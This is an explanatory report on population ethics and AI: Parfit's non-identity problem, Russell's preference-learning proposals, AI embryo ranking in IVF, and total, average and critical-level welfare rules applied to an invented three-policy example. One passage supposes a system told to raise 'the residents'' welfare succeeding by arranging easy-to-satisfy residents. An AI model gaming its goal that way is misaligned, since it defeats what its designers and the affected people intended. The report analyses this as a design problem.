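# Population ethics and AI: whose preferences count when an AI system's choices affect who will exist

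## How an AI's choices can decide who exists

Population ethics is the study of choices that affect how many people will live and who they will be. A couple deciding whether to have a third child faces such a choice, and so does a government setting a child allowance or an energy policy. The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the subject its modern shape, above all in his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

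Population ethics bears on AI because of a common idea that AI systems should find out what humans want and help bring it about. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), much of the AI safety literature treats preferences as a target for a system to infer from behaviour or feedback and then optimise for. *Position* (2026) describes the dominant method in practice as shaping models with preferences gathered from crowds of people. Following an instruction to satisfy human preferences requires knowing which humans it covers. This is usually clear, as when a system books a flight for one passenger. But some choices change which people will ever live. The set of human preferences then differs between options, so the system must decide whose preferences to include before it can use them to choose.

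### Welfare and the neutral level

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it. It can be measured on a scale where zero is the neutral level, at which a life is neither good nor bad for that person. A life above zero is worth living. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, preferred to speak of the quality of life, which he took to be broader than happiness or standard of living. He disagreed with people who deny that there could be lives not worth living. He also assumed that we can compare two people's welfare only roughly, so the exact figures common in this field are a simplification.

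The zero point of a welfare scale matters little while the population stays fixed. Suppose we have misjudged it, and everyone's welfare is really 5 points higher than we thought. If every option involves the same people, each option's total rises by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when the options involve groups of different sizes. A hundred people at 10 have more total welfare than two hundred people at 4 (1,000 against 800), but if we raise everyone by 5, the larger group has more (1,800 against 1,500). So anyone who compares populations of different sizes by adding up welfare needs to know where a life starts to be worth living, and we can't learn that from ordinary choices between goods.

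This report distinguishes between existing, future and possible people. Existing people are alive when a choice is made. Future people are those who will live later, whoever they turn out to be. Possible people are all those who would exist under at least one of the available options, including many who never will.

### Parfit's division of choices

Parfit sorted choices into three kinds by comparing who would ever live in each of two possible outcomes. In a Same People Choice, all and only the same people would live in both. In a Same Number Choice, the same number of people would live in both, but they would not all be the same people. In a Different Number Choice, the number of people would differ.

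*Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit, 2017) uses three imagined mothers to illustrate three kinds of choice. Ruth is already pregnant, and a painless treatment would let her child live to eighty instead of forty. The same child will exist whether or not she has the treatment, so this is a Same People case. Clare is not yet pregnant. If she conceives now, her child will live to forty, but if she waits two months, she will have a different child who will live to eighty. One child will exist either way, so this is a Same Number case. Any child Sarah had would live only to forty, and she must decide whether to have one at all, so her choice affects how many people will exist.

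Some choices affect future people without changing who will exist. In Parfit's example, a man leaves broken glass in a wood, and it wounds a child a hundred years later. If the man had buried the glass, the same child would have walked through the wood unharmed. He has therefore made a Same People Choice, and he has clearly harmed the child. In Clare's case, it is much harder to say whom a bad choice harms, a difficulty known as the non-identity problem.

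Same People Choices, which don't affect who will exist, are rarer than they look. Each of us grew from one particular egg and one particular sperm cell, and a conception even a few seconds earlier or later would almost certainly have involved a different sperm cell. Parfit made the weaker claim that anyone not conceived within a month of the actual time would in fact never have existed, which he thought every plausible view of identity would grant. Anything that changes when couples meet, move house or have sex will therefore eventually change who exists. Most of the effects on how many people exist are unpredictable, and Parfit thought we may ignore those. The cases that matter are those in which the chooser can foresee the effect, and AI designers are trying hard to build systems with foresight.

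Parfit came to think that the worst theoretical difficulties might be confined to Different Number Choices, and in *Postscript* (Parfit 2004) he spoke of "quarantining" them there. If he was right, an AI system that affects only which people exist raises less serious theoretical problems than one that also affects how many.

### Machines that learn what people prefer

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has worked out the preference-satisfying proposal in most detail. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, offered three principles as a guide for researchers:

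1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as it can.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell uses "preference" in a very broad sense. If you watched two films, each showing in full detail a future life you might lead, you could say which life you would rather have. A preference in his sense is a comparison of that sort, and it can reach arbitrarily far into the future. The second principle makes the machine uncertain about its objective for the sake of safety. A machine that is certain of its objective has no reason to let anyone turn it off, but an uncertain machine can treat a person's attempt to turn it off as evidence that it is doing something people do not want.

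In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine infers what a person wants from their behaviour. It begins with a probability for each of many possible accounts of what the person wants, and raises or lowers these as it observes what they do. In Russell's example, Robbie the robot observes Harriet accept a window seat without checking whether an aisle seat is free. She is in no hurry, so Robbie lowers the probability that she cares much about aisle seats.

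Since people behave differently when they know a machine is learning from them, Russell and his colleagues turned to assistance games, in which a human who knows the goal and a machine that doesn't both act to achieve it. In one game, the human, Harriet, values a paperclip at anything from 0 to 100 cents and a staple at 100 cents minus that amount. She makes two items, and then the machine, Robbie, makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The game has a single equilibrium. If Harriet values a paperclip at between 44.6 and 55.4 cents, she makes one of each item and Robbie makes 50 of each. Otherwise, she makes two of the kind she values more and Robbie makes 90 of that kind. Robbie never learns her exact valuation, but he learns enough to make the same choice he would have made had he known it.

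All of this requires a human whom the AI can observe. Later work still assumes one human and one assistant: *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends assistance games to a setting with about 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) supplies efficient learning methods for repeated play. For the many-person case, Russell imagines a separate model for each of "the billions of people on Earth", which covers only people who already exist (Gardels reprints the passage in *Human-Compatible AI*). Eckersley (2019) remarked in a footnote to *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that pooling the preferences of existing people may already commit a system to moral views that favour them.

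Russell proposes to treat everyone's preferences equally, but he says that perhaps the most important complication is the possibly vast number of people not yet born. His later chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists as an open problem how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person. He also thinks the question of population size needs solving, because machines with enough foresight may consider actions that lead to different numbers of people.

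### Routes from AI to population change

Fertility clinics are the clearest current example of AI influencing who will exist. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often yields several embryos, and someone has to decide which to transfer to the womb first. Machine-learning tools now inform that decision by analysing images of the developing embryos and scoring each one. Koplin, Johnston and colleagues (2024) report in *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* that many clinics have adopted these tools. According to the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared its first machine-learning decision tool for IVF in September 2025. Alife Health (2026) announced clearance of its own embryo-scoring product the following May.

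We know only roughly how widespread the practice is. In surveys of fertility specialists reported in *Global Trends in the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Reproductive Medicine* (Shoham, Alexandroni and colleagues, 2025), 24.8% used AI in 2022, and 53.2% used it regularly or occasionally in 2025, mostly for choosing embryos. The second survey had only 171 respondents, and people keen on AI were probably more likely to answer. IVF itself produced 95,860 babies in the United States in 2023, or 2.6% of births, according to *US IVF usage increases in 2023, leads to over 95,000 babies born* (2025).

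It is less clear that these tools lead to more births. Illingworth and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF*, randomised 1,066 patients and found clinical pregnancy in 46.5% of those whose embryo an algorithm chose, against 48.2% with the standard method. The trial could not rule out that the algorithm was worse by more than the five percentage points its designers had allowed. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* reports a second trial, with a different system, in which the algorithm did better (72.9% against 68.0%). Dirican (2026), in *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026*, notes that if a patient eventually receives every viable embryo, ranking changes only the order of transfer, not the total number of births.

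The order in which embryos are transferred may still decide who exists, though. A couple who want one child will stop when they have one, and which child they have depends on which embryo went first. This is true even if the algorithm is no better than a human. Dirican cites a study in which ten experienced embryologists each picked one embryo in 100 cases, and all ten agreed in only half of them. When experts differ that much, letting software rank the embryos will often lead to a different child being born. Embryo ranking is thus chiefly a Same Number matter, like Clare's. In a statement quoted in Dawn's *AI tools help choose best embryos for in vitro fertilisation* (2025), Koplin said that algorithms are "beginning to make decisions about who is brought into the world". In the same report, a doctor at a Paris hospital insisted that humans would go on making the decisions, with the software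 as an additional tool.

Eckersley argues that a system which helped to allocate doctors' time, laboratory tests and money would have to trade off the life span, quality of life and fertility of many people, whether or not its designers said so. The system he describes is hypothetical, but measures for making such trade-offs are already in use. Britain's National Health Service uses one that weights each expected year of life by its quality. Software that applied this measure would carry over its implications for whose lives to extend, and perhaps for who can have children.

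The remaining routes are possibilities, supported more by reasoning than by evidence that AI has had this effect. Genetic screening of embryos is the most immediate. *The new frontier in assisted reproduction* describes how AI could improve predictions of disease risk and, more controversially, of height or intelligence, which would give parents more grounds for choosing one possible child over another. Partner matching would act earlier. Parfit observed in a 1983 essay that under two different energy policies, people would increasingly marry different people and so have different children. An algorithm that suggests partners influences who marries whom directly, even if its designers never considered the next generation.

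An AI system's policy advice could change how many people exist as well as who they are. Russell thinks it quite likely that we will ask AI systems for help with climate change, and that some of the solutions will tend to limit or even reduce population. He cites China's one-child policy of 1979 as a precedent. Advice on housing or parental leave could have a similar but milder effect by changing when couples feel able to have children and how many they have.

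Finally, an AI system might raise or lower the chance that humanity survives. This is the most extreme Different Number Choice, since one of the outcomes contains no further people. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that how much weight to give extinction risk depends largely on whether, and how far, it is good that humanity continues. Extinction could also happen without violence. Parfit imagined a treatment that let everyone live for a thousand years but left them unable to have children. Everyone takes it, and human history ends when they die. He thought this would very probably be much worse than a future with people in it. An AI system that offered such a treatment could still treat every living person's choice to take it as evidence that it was giving them what they wanted.

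### Three policies for a hundred people

A made-up case with small numbers shows how much the answers can differ. An AI system advises a community of 100 existing people on how to use its land and how much to encourage large families. It has three policies to choose from. Conserve protects the land, Deplete uses it up for the benefit of those now alive, and Expand spreads it across many more people. Nobody born under one policy would have existed under another. In total, there are 450 possible people, of whom at most 350 will ever live.

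| Policy | Existing people | New people | Average welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 100 at 70 | 50 at 70 | 70 | 10,500 |
| Deplete | 100 at 72 | 50 at 50 | 64.7 | 9,700 |
| Expand | 100 at 60 | 250 at 40 | 45.7 | 16,000 |

Every life in the table is worth living. The choice between Conserve and Deplete is a Same Number Choice because 150 people live either way. Expand leads to a different number of people. The figures represent welfare, not preferences. The existing people may well care about who comes after them, but the table doesn't include that.

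If the system considers only the welfare of existing people, it should recommend Deplete, which gives them 72 each, compared with 70 and 60 under the other two policies. If it goes by the average welfare of everyone who would live, it should recommend Conserve, where the average is 70. If it goes by their total welfare, it should recommend Expand, which has by far the highest total. The facts in the table are not enough to determine which policy to recommend, because the three methods differ only in whose welfare they count and whether they divide the sum by the number of people.

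## Choices that change which people are born

Deplete seems worse than Conserve. It gives each of the 100 existing people 2 more points of welfare, but the 50 people who come later have a welfare level of 50, whereas the 50 who would come later under Conserve have a level of 70. It is hard to say what is wrong with Deplete, however, because no one belongs to both groups of 50.

### How a policy changes who is born

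Philosophers disagree about what makes each of us the person we are. On what Parfit calls the Origin View, you could only have grown from the pair of cells you did grow from. On a rival view, the philosopher Immanuel Kant was essentially whoever wrote Kant's books, so he could have had different parents. Parfit argues that both sides can agree about what would actually have happened. It is absurd to suppose that if Kant's mother had conceived a month later, some other couple's child would have written the *Critique of Pure Reason*.

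Trivial events can change when people conceive, and so which children are born. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit gives the example of the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early and so changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. Children born as a result grow up, meet people and have children of their own, so the differences spread. He thought it plausible that, two or three centuries after a community chose between two social or economic policies, everyone living there would owe their existence to the choice. He asked how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways.

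A narrow act can take much longer to affect who is born. In the same essay, Parfit describes a lazy technician who fails to check a buried tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills and injures thousands of people. Nobody's daily life changes in the meantime, so we can assume that the same people would have been born if he had checked the tank, and he has plainly harmed the victims. Parfit then imagines a community that chooses a risky energy policy because it will raise the standard of living for two centuries. The same catastrophe follows, but the policy has changed people's lives during those two centuries, and its victims would never have existed under the safer alternative. An AI system that advises a whole community on land use is closer to the community's position than to the technician's.

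### Why Deplete seems to wrong nobody

One of Parfit's cases concerns a 14-year-old girl who chooses to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives the child a bad start in life, though his life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. We might have told her that having a child now would be worse for her child. That is false of the child she actually has. The argument that she does nothing wrong runs as follows:

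1. An act wrongs someone only if it makes that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. If the girl had waited, her actual child would never have existed.
3. Her child's life is worth living, so living it is not worse for him than never existing.
4. She therefore does not wrong her child, and we can suppose that she wrongs nobody else.
5. An act that wrongs nobody is not wrong.
6. So the girl does not act wrongly.

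Parfit wanted to resist this conclusion. He thought it would have been better if the girl had waited, and the non-identity problem is the difficulty of explaining why. Boonin (2019), in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, uses a similar argument but splits the first premise into two claims: an act harms someone only if it makes them worse off, and it wrongs someone only if it harms someone. The split is useful because some critics reject the first claim and others the second.

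The problem is starker for whole communities. In the case Parfit calls Depletion, a community uses up its resources. Compared with conserving them, this makes life slightly better for three centuries and then much worse for many centuries. In one version, Greater Depletion, the later people live about as well as we do. In another, Lesser Depletion, they live much better than we do, but other people would have lived better still under conservation. In both versions, conservation would not have been better for anyone who lives in the later centuries.

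Conserve and Deplete have the same structure. Suppose a machine compares only these two policies by counting individual complaints, where a person has a complaint against one policy if the other would have left them better off. Under Deplete, the 100 existing people have 72 points each and would have had 70 under Conserve, so they have no complaint. The 50 new people have 50 each and would not have existed under Conserve, so they have none either. Under Conserve, all 100 existing people have a complaint, because each has 2 points fewer than under Deplete. The machine therefore recommends Deplete. It favors a combined gain of 200 points for existing people despite a shortfall of 1,000 points among those who come later, because the shortfall leaves no particular person worse off.

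If the later people's welfare under Deplete were only 1 instead of 50, their lives would still be worth living and the machine would still find no complaints.

Asking the people concerned would not help much. Parfit recalls a British politician who welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, and a middle-aged man who wrote angrily to *The Times* in response. The man's mother had been 14 when he was born. He granted that they had both struggled while he was small, but he now had a good life, and he asked whether the politician thought it would have been better if he had never been born. Parfit believed that the politician had implied it would have been better, and that we should agree. A system that learns from people's feedback could get feedback from the man, but not from the child his mother might have had later.

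### Comparing one possible group with another

Parfit himself replied in 1984 by rejecting the premise that an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody. He proposed the Same Number Quality Claim, or Q. According to Q, when two outcomes would contain equally many people, it is bad if the people who live are worse off than the people who could have lived instead. Q is impersonal, meaning that the bad outcome need not be worse for any particular person. It gives us a reason against Deplete, since the 50 people who come later are 20 points worse off than the 50 who could have come instead.

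His best argument for this approach is a case about two medical programmes. If a pregnant woman has condition J, her child will have a disability unless she receives a simple treatment. If a woman has condition K when she conceives, her child will have the same disability. K can't be treated, but it always disappears within two months. A health service can fund only one of two testing programmes. The first would test women during pregnancy and treat those with J. The second would test women before they conceive and advise those with K to wait. Under either programme, 1,000 fewer children a year would be born with the disability, though the second would achieve this by changing which children are born.

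If the service cancels the pregnancy tests, 1,000 children a year will have a disability that those same children could have been born without. If it cancels the tests before conception, 1,000 children a year will also be disabled, but they would never have existed had the programme gone ahead. Parfit judged the two programmes equally worthwhile. He reasoned that neither group of children would be worse off than the other, so neither had a stronger claim to help. He would have preferred the tests before conception if they had prevented a few more cases. The complaint-finding machine would fund the pregnancy tests even if the other programme prevented twice as many disabilities.

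Parfit called this the No-Difference View, on which a bad effect on future people matters just as much when it is worse for nobody in particular. Not everyone shares the judgement it rests on. In the energy essay, Parfit admitted he had no adequate reply to people who reject comparisons between those who live and those who might have lived. More than thirty years later, he noted that many people accept an intermediate view, on which we have some reason to avoid such effects, but a weaker reason than if the effects were worse for the people affected.

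The more serious trouble with Q is that it applies only when the same number of people would exist in each outcome, so it can rank Conserve above Deplete but cannot rank Expand. Parfit knew this and hoped to derive Q from a wider theory, which he called Theory X and never found. Extending Q to unequal numbers is hard because the obvious extensions lead to conclusions that many people find worse than the original problem. In his last paper, Parfit also called his reliance on impersonal principles a bad mistake. He now preferred to say that Deplete benefits the people it creates less than Conserve would have benefited the different people it would have created. That explanation works only if causing someone to exist can benefit them, which is disputed.

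If the argument is right, an adviser who tells a community that depletion would be bad for future generations is saying something false of every member of those generations. Parfit thought that people who accept the No-Difference View may use such claims as shorthand, since the claims mislead nobody about how much is at stake. He thought it would be dishonest for people who reject that view to do so, though he confessed that in their place he would be tempted to keep quiet about the problem.

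### Harm and rights without loss

Many philosophers would rather keep the idea that a wrong needs a victim and give up the claim that a victim must be worse off. One way is to argue that an act can harm someone without making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes Seana Shiffrin's example of someone who drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift to you, and it hits you on the head. The gold leaves you better off overall, but the blow still harmed you. Elizabeth Harman similarly holds that an act harms a person if it causes a bad state such as pain, disease, disability or death, whether or not the person is worse off overall. On these views, the 14-year-old girl may have harmed her child.

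This standard of harm seems too broad. Everyone who is born feels pain and dies, so all parents would harm their children. Boonin raises a similar objection to a related account by the philosopher Molly Gardner, on which a condition harms you if you would be better off existing without it. On that account, if Boonin's character Mort would be better off immortal, his parents harmed him by conceiving him. Likewise, if Xavier would be better off with X-ray vision, his parents harmed him by conceiving him without it. A defender could answer that the good in most lives justifies these harms, but the girl's child also has a life worth living, so the same answer would excuse the girl. The defender could add that she, unlike most parents, could have had a better-off child by waiting, but that again compares different possible children. Deplete is an even harder case for this standard, because the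 later people at 50 need not be in any bad state; their lives are good, only less good than other people's would have been.

Rights offer a more promising explanation of how someone can be wronged without being made worse off. In an example James Woodward uses, an airline refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life but still violated his right not to suffer discrimination. This case seems to refute the premise that a wrong must leave its victim worse off. Perhaps, then, the girl's child had a right to a good start in life, and she wronged him by creating him when she could not fulfil that right.

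Parfit's objection is that the child might waive this right. The man who wrote to *The Times* was glad to be alive and denied that his mother had wronged him. David Velleman replies that being glad to have been born doesn't amount to waiving one's birthright, and Parfit conceded that not everyone in the man's position would waive it. Rights may therefore supply part of the objection in some cases, but not in all. The later people under Deplete might claim a right to live as well as their elders, who have 72. But if the later people would have 80 under Deplete and 100 under Conserve, they would be better off than their elders under either policy and could hardly claim a right to more, even though the policies would still differ by 20 points per person. Lesser Depletion was meant to bring out this difficulty.

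Clare and Sarah, two of the mothers in Parfit's last paper, each have a child who will live to forty, but only Clare could have had a longer-lived child by waiting. Most people think that Clare acts wrongly and Sarah does not. Since both treat their actual children in the same way, the difference must lie in the other child whom Clare could have had. The comparison therefore counts against explaining Clare's wrong as either a harm to her actual child or a violation of that child's rights.

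### Looking for someone who is worse off

Other philosophers try to show that Deplete does make someone worse off, if we think of future people in terms of a role that different individuals might fill. Caspar Hare imagines Tess, whose job is to regulate road safety. Her new rules make injuries less severe, but they also change who has accidents. Jill suffers a minor injury when, without the rules, Jack would have suffered a serious one. Tess has made things worse for Jill, but she has done well by "accident victims", whoever they turn out to be, and that seems to be what her job requires. Hare argues that a mother has a similar duty to "her child", whoever that turns out to be. In Rahul Kumar's version, "her child" has a right that she give its vital interests proper weight when she decides when to conceive. On this approach, choosing Deplete lets down "the next generation", whoever its members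 turn out to be.

Parfit had already warned about this way of talking. A general could make it true that his side always wins by winning battles or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose, but only winning battles shows military skill. Similarly, we can make things better for "her child" by helping a child or by swapping one child for another, and the familiar duty to help does not obviously extend to swapping. Boonin adds that if a doctor choosing patients for a new practice had a duty to make things as good as possible for "her patients", whoever they turn out to be, she should choose healthy ones. Boonin thinks Tess has her duty because she agreed to it when she took the job, and that mothers have made no such agreement.

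Boonin's explanation of Tess's duty could apply to AI systems, because they have jobs that somebody defined. Designers could instruct a system to serve whoever lives in the community later, and the lack of an agreement would then be no objection. They would have to word the instruction carefully, because a system with the goal of raising the welfare of "the residents" could succeed as the doctor does, by arranging for residents who are easy to satisfy.

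Melinda Roberts, who wrote the Stanford entry, challenges the reasoning at a different point. Before a community chooses its policy, any particular future person has only a tiny chance of being born, whichever policy it chooses. So choosing Deplete does not noticeably improve anyone's prospects of existing, but it lowers the welfare they can expect if they are born, which makes it worse for them in expected value. This is a natural approach for a forecasting system, and it may fit many real policies. It fails where the chooser knows that the children would be different, as Clare does. The 14-year-old girl's later child would also come from a different egg. Roberts suggests that it is less clear in such cases that the choice is wrong, but this will not satisfy those who find Clare's choice plainly wrong. The proposal also does not help with Conserve and Deplete as described, since we have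 stipulated that nobody could be born under both.

### Accepting the conclusion

Boonin thinks that all these replies fail and that we should accept the conclusion. In his central example, Wilma can conceive now and have a blind child, Pebbles, or take a daily pill for two months and then conceive a sighted child, Rocks. She finds the pills inconvenient and conceives Pebbles. Boonin holds that her choice is not wrong. According to Parfit, Boonin accepts that such choices can make things go much worse, but denies that we must always prevent that. Similarly, most of us think it would be better to send a modest sum to an aid agency and save a distant child's life, but we don't think it wrong to keep the money.

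This position is harder to accept in larger cases. Boonin also considers a wealthy society that picks a slightly cheaper source of energy, knowing that its toxic waste will probably leak in five hundred years and kill tens of thousands of people. He concedes that it is hard to believe this choice is permissible, and argues only that every other solution is less plausible.

Parfit answered that it is wrong to make things go much worse when an alternative would be worse for nobody, violate no rights and have no other moral flaw. This seems right about a version of Wilma's case in which waiting is no worse for her. Parfit's answer does not settle the choice between Conserve and Deplete, because Conserve leaves each existing person 2 points worse off. Someone who agrees with Boonin could say that the community may keep those points, just as we may keep our money. But a system that advises the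 community has to rank the policies before anyone asks whether people are obliged to follow the ranking. Boonin's claim is about wrongness, so it gives the system no reason to call Deplete the better outcome.

### Doing nothing

A designer cannot avoid these questions, because no option leaves the future population alone. If the system gives no advice, the community will still follow some policy, and one group of people will be born instead of another. The people who would be born by default have no special claim to be born, since none of them exists yet.

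In Parfit's medical programmes, cancelling the tests before conception is a way of doing nothing, and because of it 1,000 children a year exist who would otherwise never have lived. Delay can also change who is born. If a system postpones its advice on housing by a month, some couples will move, meet or conceive at different times. We usually can't tell whether the people born as a result will be better or worse off, so this gives the system no reason to hurry or to wait. That changes when the effects of inaction are foreseeable. If the community is already using up its land and the system says nothing, the next 50 people will probably live at 50.

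The common view that it is worse to harm people than to fail to help them does not easily justify silence here, because that distinction usually depends on there being someone whom the act would harm or the omission would leave without help. Neither recommending Deplete nor staying silent while the community depletes its land would make any of the later 50 people worse off. Parfit observed that we can avoid giving people reasons to complain about what we did to them by doing nothing, but he thought that it also matters morally to act well. A system that aims only to avoid complaints has no reason to act well.

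## Total, average and critical-level rules, and the repugnant conclusion

Parfit's Same Number Quality Claim ranks Conserve above Deplete, but it does not apply to Expand, under which 350 people live instead of 150. An adviser who wants to rank all three policies needs a rule for weighing the number of people against how well they live. Four of the best-known rules use only the number of people in a population (N) and their average welfare (W).

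### Four formulas

For a population of N people with average welfare W, the total view assigns the value N × W, which is the sum of their welfare, and the average view assigns W. A critical-level rule uses a welfare level c and assigns N × (W − c), so a new life changes the value by its welfare minus c, which is a loss if its welfare is below c. The total view is the special case in which c is zero.

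A variable-value rule is a compromise between the total and average views. It multiplies average welfare, W, by g(N), which rises with population size, N, but by less with each added person, and never exceeds a fixed limit. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed g(N) = 1 + k + k<sup>2</sup> + … + k<sup>N−1</sup>, where k is between 0 and 1. As Arrhenius (2000) explains in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, this rule behaves like the total view when the population is small and like the average view when it is large. The closer k is to 1, the larger the population can get before its size stops making much difference.

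Here is what each rule gives for the three policies. The figures are comparable only within a row.

| Rule | Formula | Conserve | Deplete | Expand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | N × W | 10,500 | 9,700 | 16,000 |
| Average | W | 70 | 64.7 | 45.7 |
| Critical level, c = 30 | N × (W − 30) | 6,000 | 5,200 | 5,500 |
| Variable value, k = 0.99 | W × g(N) | 5,450 | 5,035 | 4,436 |

All four rules rank Conserve above Deplete, because 150 people live under both and average welfare is higher under Conserve. The rules differ on where they rank Expand, and for two of them the ranking depends on the parameter chosen. If we raise k from 0.99 to 0.999, the variable-value rule ranks Expand above Conserve, by 13,506 to 9,755.

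The critical-level rule ranks Expand above Conserve only when c is below 27.5, because Expand's value minus Conserve's is 5,500 − 200c. When c is 27.5, the 250 people born under Expand contribute 3,125 and the 50 born under Conserve contribute 2,125, and the difference of 1,000 offsets what the existing people lose under Expand. Above 27.5, Conserve ranks first, and above 31.5, Expand also ranks below Deplete. A designer who set c at 28 instead of 27 would therefore change the community's future, and could not tell from any fact about the community which number is right.

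### Adding up small amounts of welfare

A hundred people at welfare level 70 have a total welfare of 7,000. On the total view, a population of 7,001 people at level 1 is better, because its total is 7,001. Dividing the total welfare of any flourishing population by a tiny positive welfare level gives the number of people at that level who would match its total. A population with more people than that at the same tiny level has a higher total, so the total view ranks it as better.

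Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. In his version, a much larger population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a flourishing population of at least ten billion people. Arrhenius, paraphrasing Parfit, describes two ways a life could be barely worth living. Its ecstasies might only just outweigh its agonies, or its good things might all be of poor quality, such as working on an assembly line, eating potatoes and listening to Muzak.

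The total view also has a worse implication, which philosophers call the very repugnant conclusion. A population of 100 people at −70, whose lives are far worse than nothing, and 14,001 people at 1 also has a total of 7,001. On this view, it too is better than 100 people at 70, whose total is 7,000.

Expand is a mild step in the same direction. If the community had a fourth policy under which 16,001 people would live at 1, an adviser following the total view would have to recommend it over Expand. *Population Ethics*, an online survey of the main theories, points out that following the total view doesn't mean maximising the number of people in practice, since growth that ignores the quality of lives is unlikely to produce the highest total. That is a reasonable answer for a government choosing among ordinary policies, but it is less reassuring about a system that can search through many unusual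 ones.

### The mere addition paradox

It would be natural to conclude that the total view is simply wrong. But Parfit found an argument that leads to the repugnant conclusion without assuming the total view. It compares three populations, to which we can give numbers:

- A has 100 people at 70.
- A+ has the same 100 people at 70 and another 100 people at 40.
- B has 200 people at 56.

A+ seems no worse than A, because the original people are just as well off and the extra people have lives worth living. B seems better than A+, because it has a higher total (11,200 against 11,000), a higher average (56 against 55) and no inequality. If both judgments are right, B cannot be worse than A. If we also assume that any two populations are either equally good or one is better than the other, then B is better than A.

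We can then start again from B. Each round doubles the population and leaves everyone at four-fifths of the previous level. After 19 rounds, the population has gone from 100 people at 70 to about 52 million people at 1.

To stop this, we have to reject a step. Few people want to deny that B is better than A+. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels instead question whether "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next, so that B could be better than A+ and A+ no worse than A without B being better than A. This can leave anyone who has to give advice with no best option to recommend. If A+ is better than A, as some people think, and A is better than B, then each of the three is worse than one of the others.

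Critics of the argument usually reject the claim that A+ is no worse than A. Parfit himself came to doubt it for some cases. He told Arrhenius that if the extra people's lives are only just worth living, most people find it easy to believe that adding them makes things worse. Someone who agrees can accept the early rounds of the argument, in which the extra people live fairly well, and reject later ones once their welfare falls below some threshold, which is in effect a critical level. On the average view, the argument fails at the first addition.

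### The price of using averages

On the average view, A+ is worse than A because the extra people lower the average from 70 to 55. A few terrible lives can lower an average less than many good ones. Suppose 100 people live at 70, and we can add either 5 people at −50 or 50 people at 40 without affecting anyone else. Adding the five lowers the average to 64.3, while adding the fifty lowers it to 60. So on the average view, creating five people whose lives are worse than nothing is better than creating fifty whose lives are good.

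A rule implies what Arrhenius named the sadistic conclusion if it sometimes ranks adding lives with welfare below zero as better than adding lives with welfare above zero, when neither addition would affect anyone else's welfare.

The average view has other strange results. Parfit imagined a hell whose sadistic tyrants promise to make any children we have suffer slightly less than we do. Having children would raise the average, so on this view we ought to have them. A world containing one extremely happy person is also better, on the average view, than a world of ten billion people who are each very slightly less happy.

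Variable-value rules can also rank adding a miserable life above adding lives worth living. In Arrhenius's example, k is 0.9 and the population starts with one person at welfare 100. Adding two people at welfare 1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94. In large populations, the rule resembles the average view whatever k is, and such cases become easy to construct.

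Theodore Sider described a variant that discounts people individually. The best-off person counts in full, the next best-off counts for k times their welfare, the next for k<sup>2</sup>, and so on, with a parallel ranking for people below zero. Adding a good life then never makes things worse. But the rule gives more weight to the people who are best off. With k at 0.5, two people with welfare of 50 each have a combined value of 75. If one has 60 and the other 35, the value is 77.5, even though total welfare is lower and less equal. Sider himself rejected the rule for this reason.

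Another repair is to let each additional good life add less value, while counting every bad life in full. *Population Ethics* describes the drawback using a world with many happy people and a few miserable ones, which we judge to be good overall. If the population keeps growing in the same proportions, the value added by the happy lives levels off while the misery keeps adding up. The rule eventually counts the world as bad, although each person's chance of a happy life is no lower than it was in the smaller world.

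### Critical levels and critical ranges

A critical level above zero blocks the repugnant conclusion in its original form, because lives barely worth living now lower a population's value. But it leads to the sadistic conclusion, for a different reason. With c at 30, adding 5 people at −100 changes the value by 5 × −130, or −650, while adding 100 people at 20 changes it by 100 × −10, or −1,000. Under this rule, it is therefore better to add the five terrible lives than the 100 lives worth living.

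Arrhenius also shows that, however dreadful a population is, the rule ranks some population in which every life is worth living as worse. For example, when the critical level c is 30, a thousand people at welfare −100 have a total value of −130,000, while 13,001 people at welfare 20 have a total value of −130,010.

He also describes a case in which the rule ranks one outcome below another even though everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other. Ten childless people each have a welfare level of 10. If they have ten children between them, the children will have a level of 15, and the parents will also rise to 15 because the children improve their lives. Total and average welfare both rise, and there is no inequality. But the outcome's value falls from −200 to −300 because twice as many people are below the critical level.

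Raising or lowering c only replaces one problem with another. With c at 30, the rule ranks 4,001 people at 31 above 100 people at 70. If life at 31 is meagre, this is little better than the repugnant conclusion. If life at 31 is good, the rule has the opposite problem, because it ranks a single person at 30 above a billion people at 29.

Some philosophers have therefore replaced the single critical level with a range. Adding a life above the range makes the outcome better, and adding one below it makes the outcome worse. Adding a life within the range makes it neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good. *Population Ethics* calls such lives "meh". One way to apply the idea is to compare two populations at every critical level in the range and call one better only if it ranks higher at all of them.

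Suppose the range of critical levels runs from 0 to 40. Conserve is better than Deplete at every level in that range. Expand is better than Conserve at levels below 27.5 and worse at levels above it, so the rule ranks neither as better overall. A system using this rule could advise the community against Deplete but could not choose between Conserve and Expand.

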